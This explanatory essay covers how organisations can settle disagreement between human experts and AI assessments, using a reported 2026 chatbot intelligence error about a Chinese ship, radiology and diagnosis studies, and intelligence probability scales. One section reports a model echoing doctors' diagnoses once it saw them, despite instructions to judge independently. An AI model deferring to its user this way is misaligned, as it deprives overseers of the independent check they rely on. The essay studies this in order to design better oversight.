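# Institutional procedures for resolving disagreement between human experts and AI assessments

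## What a procedure for disagreement between experts and AI has to achieve

Many organisations now have two judgments on the same question, one from a human expert and one from an AI system. A radiologist and an image classifier may assess the same scan, or an intelligence analyst and a language model the same intercepts. When their answers differ, somebody has to decide which one the organisation will act on. A procedure for resolving disagreement sets out who judges first, what each side may see, which disagreements warrant review, who makes the final decision, and what happens to the rejected view. Intelligence and diplomatic services have had such rules for dissent among people for decades, but rules for disagreement between people and AI are newer and much less settled.

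### The ship report of spring 2026

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials checked the report's source, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

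CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources. According to the CNN passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), all four described plans to intercept the vessel, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two, one of whom also described the boarding preparations, said that military aircraft were already in the air. The often-repeated line that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" comes from one person. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Other outlets' versions derive from CNN's, so they are not additional evidence.

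How the error spread matters more here than the near-intercept it led to. According to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), the analyst queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and produced the false identification. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific. In the slightly different version in Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst worked at Special Operations Command and the information came from the Pacific command. Ynet adds that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government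 product.

The second use of AI probably caused much of the damage, although it sounds harmless. Military readers are used to trusting documents in that format, and nothing in this one's appearance would have led a commander to ask whether a person had worked out what was in the hold.

In the published account, nobody had read the manifest and formed a view of the cargo independently of the chatbot's answer. The report carried a human analyst's authority, but its mistaken conclusion came from the chatbot. A rule requiring escalation whenever the analyst and the AI differ would not have helped, because there was no separate human judgment to compare with the AI's.

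A late check of the basis for the report saved the situation. Nobody has said publicly what prompted the check, and it does not seem to have been a required step. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the services had no standardised joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when they identify and select targets.

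Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have since asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine the episode. Their letter also cites public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, Iran. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

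Even if every detail is right, this is one error that somebody caught. It doesn't show how often the same chatbot reads a manifest correctly, or how often an unaided analyst misreads one. An organisation that reacted by banning chatbots from analysis might end up with more false reports. To find out, it would have to compare whole policies over many cases, as in the arithmetic further down.

### Two ways to fail, and the person in between

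An AI assessment is an AI system's judgment about a fact or a future event. It may be a score, a probability or a written analysis. The chatbot's identification of the cargo was one example. Fortune (2024) describes another, in which the contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine for a US government client, four months ahead and with 80% certainty. The forecast turned out to be right and the cargo identification wrong, but a client who received either one could not have known that at the time and would have faced the same problem of deciding what to do with it.

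One bad way to deal with disagreement is rubber-stamping, which means accepting the AI assessment without a check that could have changed the result. An analyst who reads a chatbot's answer twice, finds it well written and signs it is rubber-stamping, because rereading could not have changed the result, whereas going back to the manifest and looking up the listed goods could have. By this definition, the commanders who received the ship report were also rubber-stamping until the late check, though they did not know there was a machine to defer to.

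The opposite failure is reflexive override, which means rejecting the AI assessment because it came from a machine or contradicts the expert, without examining its basis. A client would have made this mistake if they had dismissed the Ukraine forecast on the grounds that software cannot understand the Kremlin, without asking what data the 80% was based on. Reflexive override becomes more tempting after a scare like the one over the ship, and it is easy to mistake for prudence.

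Rubber-stamping and reflexive override describe how someone reached a decision, and the decision itself may still be correct. Someone who rubber-stamps a good model's assessments will be right most of the time, as will someone who reflexively overrides a bad model's. Experiments have found the tendencies behind both habits. Psychologists call them automation bias, which is following a machine's advice against other available evidence, and algorithm aversion, which is rejecting that advice even when the machine is more accurate. Both habits are a problem for an organisation because they use no information about the case at hand, so someone who always defers or always refuses cannot tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

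The adjudicator is the person or panel that settles a disagreement between an expert and an AI assessment. It might be a senior analyst, a committee or, in a small office, the same expert looking again, though that is a weak arrangement. The officials who checked the ship report came close to this role, but they had only one judgment to review and had to discover for themselves that it needed checking.

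An adjudicator in this sense deals with analytic dissent, which is disagreement about what is true or likely rather than about what policy to follow. Two people who agree completely about whether the ship carried nuclear components can still disagree about whether to board a Chinese vessel in the middle of a war. An officer who thinks boarding would be reckless has a motive to doubt the report about the cargo, though the doubt may still be sound. A procedure has to let the adjudicator first decide what the ship carried, based on the evidence about the cargo.

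### How the agencies settle it among people, and where AI has come in

US intelligence agencies have an elaborate procedure for handling disagreements with one another. Its best-known product is the National Intelligence Estimate, a formal judgment issued on behalf of all the agencies. Policymakers, military commanders or Congress can ask for one. The National Intelligence Council writes these joint papers for the director of national intelligence. A senior officer at the Council takes charge and circulates terms of reference, which set the questions and divide up the drafting. After one or more analysts write a draft, representatives of the agencies meet and go through it line by line, while the agencies that collected the raw intelligence review how reliable the sources are. Many differences are resolved by changing the wording. An agency that still disagrees can have its view printed in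 the estimate under its own name. Finally, the heads of the agencies review the text together in a meeting chaired by the director. The process usually takes months.

The procedure depends on conditions that held when all the participants were people. Each agency brings a judgment made by its own analysts. Its representative can explain the reasons for that judgment and can concede a point or refuse to. Readers know whose view they are reading. The ship report met none of these conditions. It was also a fast operational product from one analyst, of a kind that would never go through a months-long process. A procedure for AI assessments will often have to finish within hours.

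The reader of an intelligence report can rarely make up for a gap in the procedure because of what intelligence is for. Martin's *AI and expertise*, an article in the CIA's own journal by a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers hand over their "senses and sense-making" to a service because they cannot watch a foreign government's deliberations or inspect an enemy's missiles. If the analyst then hands part of the sense-making to a chatbot, the decision-maker, who agreed to the first delegation, may not know that a second has taken place.

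It is hard to tell from outside how common this second delegation has become. The use of generative AI for American agencies is older than ChatGPT. Fortune traces it to a 2019 operation called Sable Spear, in which a contractor's system wrote evidence summaries for potential criminal cases. In the summer of 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech," according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*. The agency also turned its digital innovation office into a Directorate of Mission Systems, responsible for cybersecurity and data infrastructure, and set out to make commercial technology quicker to buy, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026). The leadership's attitude and the reorganisation make it likely that more analysis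 will start from a machine's draft, but they do not show what share does so already.

The Pentagon has moved in the same direction. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy for an "AI-first" force, with AI supporting decisions from campaign planning to strikes. According to Schuler, the department's principles require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, and personnel to exercise appropriate judgment over its use. But CNN found that different organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what an AI produces. Almost anyone could claim to have exercised "appropriate judgment", including the analyst who sent out the ship report, so a usable standard has to make it clear when a procedure fails to meet it.

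### A standard in 1,000 cases

Suppose an organisation faces 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and for each one it has an AI assessment and a separately formed expert judgment. The AI is right in 900 and the expert in 850. Suppose too that their errors are independent, meaning that the expert is no more likely to be wrong on the questions the AI gets wrong than on the rest. (The numbers are invented, and chosen to be easy to work with.)

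The expert is then right in 85% of the 900 cases the AI gets right, so both are right in 765 cases and only the AI is right in 135. Of the 100 cases the AI gets wrong, the expert is right in 85 and both are wrong in 15. They disagree in 135 + 85 = 220 cases.

An organisation that always sides with the AI gets 765 + 135 = 900 right. One that always sides with the expert gets 765 + 85 = 850. An adjudicator who picks the correct side in 165 of the 220 disagreements, or 75%, brings the total to 930, which is better than either party alone. A perfect adjudicator would reach 985.

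To do better than simply accepting the AI's answer, a review has to pick the right side in more than 135 of the 220 disagreements, or 61%. A coin flip would be right in 110, for a total of 875 correct answers. That is 25 fewer than accepting the AI, and the organisation would also have paid for 220 reviews. Even a review that beats chance by being right 60% of the time would get three fewer cases right than accepting the AI, though it would feel like a success to the people running it.

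The same condition looks easier to meet when one counts overrides. A review beats simply accepting the AI's answers exactly when more than half of its overrides are right, because each correct override adds one to the AI's 900 correct answers and each wrong one subtracts one. The adjudicator with 165 correct picks, for example, might have overruled the AI 90 times, rightly in 60 cases and wrongly in 30, for a net gain of 30. A review does not need many overrides to help, since ten overrides of which eight are right add six correct answers. Reflexively overriding the AI in all 220 disagreements would be right 85 times and wrong 135 times, which would lower the total to 850.

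The break-even point moves with the two parties' accuracy. If $g$ is the number of cases by which the AI beats the expert overall and $d$ is the number of disagreements, the AI must be right in $(d+g)/2$ of the disagreements, so the share a review has to exceed is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{g}{2d}.$$

With $g = 50$ and $d = 220$ this comes to 61%. If the two are equally good, $g$ is zero and any adjudicator who is right more than half the time helps. If a new model is right in 960 cases, the expert stays at 850 and their errors are independent, they disagree in 178 cases and the accuracy the adjudicator needs on those cases rises to 81%. The adjudicator who was right 75% of the time, and who used to add 30 correct answers, would now lower the total from 960 to about 950. A procedure can therefore go from useful to harmful without anyone in it getting worse at their job. Because models improve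 quickly, an organisation should expect to redo this calculation fairly often. Where the expert is more accurate than the model, the roles are swapped and the procedure has to beat the expert's record.

The assumption that experts and AI systems err independently was optimistic. They often read the same sources, and a false source will mislead both. A model trained on an organisation's past judgments may learn its past mistakes. The expert may also have seen the AI's answer before forming a view. In the table, the AI still gets 900 right and the expert 850, and only the number of errors they share changes.

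| Cases where both are wrong | Disagreements | AI right / expert right | Share a review must exceed | Total if the adjudicator is right in 75% | Total with a perfect adjudicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 220 | 135 / 85 | 61% | 930 | 985 |
| 45 | 160 | 105 / 55 | 66% | 915 | 955 |
| 75 | 100 | 75 / 25 | 75% | 900 | 925 |

With 75 shared errors, an adjudicator who is right three times in four adds nothing. A review can add at most as many correct answers as there are cases in which the expert is right and the AI is wrong. If the expert were wrong in all 100 of the AI's error cases, there would be no such cases, and no adjudicator could improve on the AI. This is why it helps to keep the expert's judgment separate from the AI's, even when the expert is the weaker of the two.

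The table also shows that a low rate of disagreement can be misleading. Disagreements fall from 220 to 100, but neither the staff nor the AI has become more accurate, and three quarters of the AI's errors now pass without an objection. A manager who saw only the drop in disagreements might well conclude that the staff and the AI had learned to work together.

The example treats all errors as equal, although a false report of nuclear parts on a Chinese ship and a missed shipment of real ones have very different consequences. An organisation that knows those consequences should weigh the cases accordingly. The example also allows only two answers. When a question has many possible answers, such as "what is in the hold?", the expert and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. An adjudicator who may only choose between them then cannot reach the right answer, so a good procedure also allows a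 third.

In 15 of the cases in the first row, the expert and the AI are both wrong. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers must match, so these cases look like the 765 where both are right. A procedure that starts with a disagreement never reaches them, so even the perfect adjudicator gets only 985 cases right. The ship report was an error of this kind, since the analyst's report and the chatbot's answer matched. An organisation can find such errors only by auditing some of the cases where the expert and the AI agreed.

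## Getting each judgment before it is influenced by the other

The first step is to have the expert and the AI system answer the same question separately, and to store both answers before anyone compares them. The agencies behind a National Intelligence Estimate likewise form their own views before the drafting session. This separation is harder to maintain with AI because a model's answer takes seconds and often appears on the same screen as the evidence, and an analyst who has read it can no longer give an independent judgment.

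The expert's record can be short, with an answer, a probability and the evidence that mattered most. The software timestamps the entry and locks it. A matching entry holds the AI assessment, the exact question and the documents that went with it. Experts may change their minds once they see the AI assessment, but they record the change in a second entry and the first stays as it was.

### Three orders of work

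| Order | What happens | Time | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | The expert reads the AI assessment, then answers | Usually the least, since the expert can skip or shorten the unaided work | The expert adopts the AI's mistakes, and no unaided judgment exists for comparison |
| Expert first | The expert answers, then reads the AI assessment and may revise | A full unaided judgment, plus reading and revising | The expert clings to the first answer, and a model that receives that answer may repeat it |
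| Parallel | Both answer without access to the other's answer, and the organisation then compares them | A full unaided judgment, plus the comparison | Slips that either side could have caught at once turn into disagreements that somebody has to sort out |

Expert-first and parallel work take about the same effort from the expert. The model can run while the expert is reading, so withholding the expert's view from the model adds almost no delay. Most of the effort goes into the expert's unaided judgment, and AI-first work is attractive mainly because it saves some of that effort.

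Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both led to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings both contributed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the opposite error in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By the paper's account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

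### Experts who see the AI assessment first

In the best-known experiment on wrong AI advice, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

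Radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists graded 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

As Diagnostic Imaging noted, the researchers did not measure how the same radiologists did without AI, so the drop from 80% to 20% does not show how much harm the AI caused. The radiologists might have misread some of those 12 mammograms anyway, and the correct suggestions may have raised the 80%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated and that the researchers chose its error rate. A deployed system that is wrong in 2% of cases would do less harm in total, although each wrong suggestion might be just as persuasive.

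A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, compared how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which flagged harmless features of blood vessels as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with these harmless features as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false markings. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience seems to have protected readers more here than in the mammography experiment, but a study of nine readers is a weak basis for exempting senior staff.

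Seeing the AI's assessment first may also change how hard experts look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study that tracked radiologists' eyes. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancer less often and for less time. Experts can check a warning, but they tend to stop searching after an all-clear. The same probably applies to an analyst whose model flags nothing alarming in a batch of intercepts.

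### Experts who answer first

Horowitz and Kahn used the expert-first order with members of the public. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. They could keep their answer or switch.

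Participants switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the predicted chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI trust it more than novices or well-informed people do. Switching also varied with confidence in the task. People who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores.

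The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so switching was not in itself a mistake. The curve shows who switches more readily in response to advice, which helps in deciding whom to train, but it does not show who switches only when the advice is right.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% and 18%, according to the paper's statistical model. The cadets also switched answers nearly twice as often when the source was supposedly well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public barely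 distinguished between tested and untested sources. Military training may explain the difference, but the public took the test three years earlier and the cadets knew more about AI.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably misleading as evidence of strong algorithm aversion. The paper describes excluding rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, yet its count of 516 trials with AI advice is too high for that. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four ninths of rounds, there would be about 524 such trials before any exclusion. If the matching rounds were included, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer after receiving matching advice would count as having rejected correct advice.

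Research on forecasting provides better evidence that people reject good advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became more reluctant to use it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. An organisation therefore cannot count on a model's good track record to persuade its experts to use it.

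In three studies reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) paid participants for accuracy and had them choose between their own forecasts and an imperfect model's. Participants chose the model considerably more often when they could modify its forecasts, and did better as a result. They still preferred a modifiable model when the researchers allowed only very small changes.

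Letting experts adjust an AI's forecast encourages them to use it, but it is a poor way to get a second opinion. A forecast that an expert has changed by a few points is still mostly the model's, and if the organisation records it as the expert's judgment, that judgment will nearly always agree with the AI's. Experts can adjust the AI's number after they have recorded their own.

Aversion to algorithms is not universal either. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argued that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and pointed to how widely people already rely on algorithms for advice. The two findings are compatible if aversion sets in mostly after people have watched an algorithm fail. If so, the same staff might accept a new system's assessments without scrutiny for months, then reflexively override them after one embarrassing error, so an organisation needs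 safeguards against both from the start.

### How experts weigh an AI probability

Even an expert who has formed an independent view may combine it badly with the AI's. The most detailed evidence comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), in which 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays from 324 patients. They worked with and without predictions from CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the classifier never used. Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays under every condition, at least two weeks apart. Others read 50 patients' X-rays without AI and then the same 50 with it. The study measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five specialists.

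CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to those predictions and they took 4% longer, but on average they became no more accurate. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4%. The predictions had no average benefit because they improved accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

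To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists updated their estimates. It works in odds, the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \cdot \log(\text{AI evidence}) + d \cdot \log(\text{own odds})$$

The AI evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. Someone who combined the two sources correctly would have $b = d = 1$, and would count only what the AI adds to what they already know. The estimates were 0.26 for $b$, the weight on the AI evidence, and 0.88 for $d$, the weight on the radiologist's own assessment, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. If a radiologist starts at 50% and receives new AI evidence of 9 to 1, their estimate should rise to 90%, but with these weights it rises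 only to about 64%.

The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence, even though it came from the X-ray they had just read. If the AI gives a 30% probability for a rare condition, that alone is a reason for concern. But it may be a reason for less concern if the radiologist has already seen the shadow behind the prediction and judged the condition more likely than that. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates when they should have lowered them.

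Recording the expert's view first does not correct either mistake. Agarwal and colleagues found no effect of order on diagnostic quality. But an unaided estimate lets the organisation combine the two judgments itself. One common measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the abnormality gets a higher score than one without it. On this measure CheXpert alone scored 0.85, and a formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' unaided estimates scored 0.88. The researchers fitted that formula to the same cases, so the gain may be slightly overstated. Still, the radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI lacked, and most of it was lost when they combined the two judgments in their heads.

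### The order of advice with language models

CheXpert outputs a list of probabilities, whereas a language model also gives reasons and the user can argue with it, so the older results might not carry over to language models. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested two orders of advice with 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its diagnosis with the doctor's. One group saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other answered first, gave their answers to the model, and could then revise them.

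Doctors using only conventional resources scored 75%. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who saw it after making their own assessment scored 82%. The three-point difference between the AI groups could easily be chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which a doctor would act on, and that difference is less likely to be chance. The AI-first group averaged 631 seconds per case and the AI-second group 688. Six doctors in the AI-second group did not always follow the instructions, and excluding them raises that group's average to 723 seconds.

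Doctors did better with the AI than unaided whether they or the AI answered first, whereas Agarwal and colleagues found no average gain from AI. An earlier trial by some of the same researchers had also found no significant gain when doctors used an ordinary chatbot on the same cases, so using a system built to set the two views side by side may matter more than who answers first. Recording the doctor's answer first did not measurably improve the doctor's final answer and may have made it slightly worse.

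That is a fair argument for AI-first work when an organisation only wants one good answer per case. But GPT-4 alone scored 87% and neither group of doctors beat it, so always accepting the AI's answer would have done at least as well on these cases and taken none of the doctors' time. To do better than that, an organisation has to know where its experts are right and the AI is wrong. It can't learn this from AI-first work, which leaves no unaided expert judgments to compare with the AI's.

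Nearly all of these experiments used doctors, students or the public. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from Dstl, the UK's defence laboratory, explains why intelligence analysts rarely appear in such trials. Few analysts are free to take part, permission is slow, and researchers can seldom learn what would have happened after a different decision. Many intelligence questions also have no equivalent of an agreed diagnosis. One judgment probably influences another among analysts too, but the percentages from these experiments are not a reliable guide to how much.

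### When the model has seen the expert's answer

The order of work affected the AI most. Everett and colleagues took 29 cases from each group and checked whether all three of the doctor's diagnoses also appeared in the list the model was meant to produce independently. They did in one case (3%) when the model had not received the doctor's answers, and in 14 cases (48%) when it had. For recommended next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%.

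The model had instructions to analyse each case independently, so such an instruction is not enough to keep its judgment independent. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a language model's tendency to side with its user. The comparison is small, the researchers made it after the trial ended, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4. An organisation should measure the effect in its own system before relying on the 48% figure.

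Such agreement looks like confirmation but is much weaker evidence than independent agreement. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions with independent errors, the expert and the AI agree in 780 cases and are right in 765 of those, or 98%. Now suppose that the model sees the expert's answer, repeats it in half the cases and judges the other half independently. They agree in 890 cases and are right in about 808 of those, or 91%. The expert alone was right 85% of the time, so the model's agreement adds 6 percentage points instead of 13. The more serious problem is that the model catches fewer of the expert's 150 errors, contradicting the expert in about 68 of them instead of 135.

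To avoid revealing the expert's view to the model, someone should write the question before the expert answers it, and give the expert and the model the same wording. For example, "What are the most likely uses of these goods?" avoids the hint in "Confirm that these goods are centrifuge parts." The model should get the original documents rather than an analyst's summary, because what the summary leaves out reflects the analyst's conclusion, even if unstated. File names, margin comments and a chatbot's stored memory of earlier conversations can also reveal the expert's view.

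Each case also needs a new session, because earlier answers can affect later ones. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), three language models each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders, judging all 30 in a single conversation each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals right after a rejection and 66.6% right after an acceptance. Similarly, a model that has just called one shipment suspicious may be slightly more likely to clear the next one as a result.

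An organisation can use old cases to measure how much an AI defers to the analyst. It runs each question in four separate sessions, two with no view attached, one with a note that the analyst believes one answer, and one with a note that the analyst believes the opposite. It needs two neutral runs because a model's answers vary a little even when the question stays the same. If the answers follow the note much more often than the two neutral runs differ, the organisation should not count an AI assessment as a second judgment when the analyst had already given an opinion in that conversation.

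The model can see the expert's view once the organisation has stored both first answers. According to *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions*, a trade report on a small study of doctors in training, models improved markedly when they received the pooled diagnoses of several doctors. The organisation can start a second session, give the model the expert's answer and reasons, and ask for objections. It should file the model's response as a revision, next to the expert's own revision.

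### Signs that the first judgments are not independent

Blank entries are the easiest sign to spot that experts are not recording their own judgments first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, six of the 43 doctors who were supposed to answer first departed from the procedure in at least one case, for example by pasting in only the case description and leaving out their own answers. They were volunteers in a one-hour session, and busy staff will probably skip this step more often. If the expert's entry is empty, the organisation has only an AI assessment, and a later "I agree" from the expert is not a second independent judgment.

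A first judgment entered late can look as complete as one entered on time, so somebody has to check the log. It should show when the expert saved the first judgment and when they first opened the AI assessment. Any judgment saved after that opening counts as AI-first work. Other warning signs are a sudden drop in the time people spend on first judgments and a batch of entries saved within minutes at the end of a shift. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal, proposes that analysts mark which parts of a product came from AI and record their prompts, and that agencies keep audit logs. The article doesn't specify the order of work, but logs like these would show it.

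First judgments that almost always match the AI's are harder to interpret. In the 1,000-case example, independent judgments agree 78% of the time, so 97% would be suspicious, though easy questions and shared sources also produce agreement. To find the cause, the organisation can withhold the AI assessment entirely on a random sample of cases until the expert has answered. If agreement is 80% on those cases and 97% on the rest, experts are seeing the AI's answer early. If it is 97% on both, the questions may be easy, or the experts may be consulting another chatbot. Near-identical wording in the experts' reasons suggests they are using a chatbot.

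It is also worth taking a few seconds to record a one-line reason whenever an expert revises a judgment after seeing the AI's output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiologists in training graded mammograms, saw the AI's output, and gave a reason for anything they changed. Some changed a grade because they noticed a finding they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A recorded reason lets an adjudicator distinguish these cases and check any finding the expert cites, such as a missed mass.

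Once an expert has seen the AI assessment, the simplest way to get an independent judgment is to ask a colleague who has not seen it. If there is no such colleague, waiting may help. Agarwal and colleagues left at least two weeks between readings and found no sign that an AI prediction from an earlier session still influenced the radiologist's estimate, but few intelligence questions can be left that long.

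## Stating likelihood and confidence so that judgments can be compared

Once the expert's and the AI's entries are both in the log, it is hard to tell whether they disagree if one is a phrase and the other a percentage. It can be hard even when everyone has agreed on the same phrase. In March 1951, US agencies concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board responsible for the estimates, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls that he then asked his fellow board members what odds they had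 meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20.

About twenty specialists had worked on that draft, and the agency heads had reviewed it. The full procedure for settling disagreement revealed none, because people who expected an attack and people who didn't could both accept the wording. It was the 29th estimate in about five months, and Kent wondered how many of the others had the same flaw.

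People can also seem to disagree when they don't. Kent noticed that when the evidence favoured one function for a site over the alternatives, photo-interpreters called that function "possible", whereas he would have called it "probable". An interpreter and an estimator could therefore agree about an airfield but appear to disagree.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart that tied five phrases to odds. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 percentage points. They had dropped an earlier version with eleven phrases because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Some colleagues laughed at the chart. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that it gave language a false precision. They also argued that many readers are poets too and will miss a writer's exact meaning, and Kent had no answer to this.

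### The American and British scales

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets the terms the agencies' analysts must use to express likelihood. British analysts use a "probability yardstick", which Defence Intelligence first developed in the early 2000s, according to the UK government. The current version is in the government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

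| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
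| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The American and British scales are similar, but the same probability can fall under different terms. A 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The American ranges share endpoints, so an analyst who estimates exactly 80% can choose between "likely" and "very likely". The British ranges have gaps between them, so 52% has no term.

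The UK government explains that its analysts use words because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. That concern is reasonable for readers of a finished report, but it is a poor reason to keep numbers out of the log. Estimates of 56% and 79% are both "likely" in American usage, so if one of them came from an AI system as a percentage, converting it into a word discards the difference the adjudicator wants to compare. A recorded number can still be turned into a word later, whereas recovering a number from a word requires asking the person again.

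Both governments also ask analysts to state their confidence, which describes the basis for a judgment rather than the likelihood of the event. Under the directive, confidence may depend on the logic and evidence behind the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well the analyst understands the topic. An analyst can have high confidence that an event is unlikely, or low confidence that it is almost certain. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because a hurried reader can easily take "high confidence" to mean a high chance. Analysts should also explain where the uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change it.

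### How readers take the words

An official scale helps only if readers use it. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle et al., 2019) tested the American terms on 924 people online. One group read statements with no numbers, a second could click to open the directive's table, a third could hover over a term to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets in the text, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Only the brackets made a substantial difference. Readers who saw them interpreted the terms in line with the directive's ranges 66% of the time on average, compared with 32% for readers who saw no numbers.

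Some of Kent's supporters wanted his chart printed inside the back cover of every estimate. Judging by this experiment, few readers would have turned to it. Even with the numbers in front of them, readers gave the terms a different meaning from the official one about a third of the time, so the poets were partly right about readers. The participants were members of the public, though, and officials who see the terms every day may do better.

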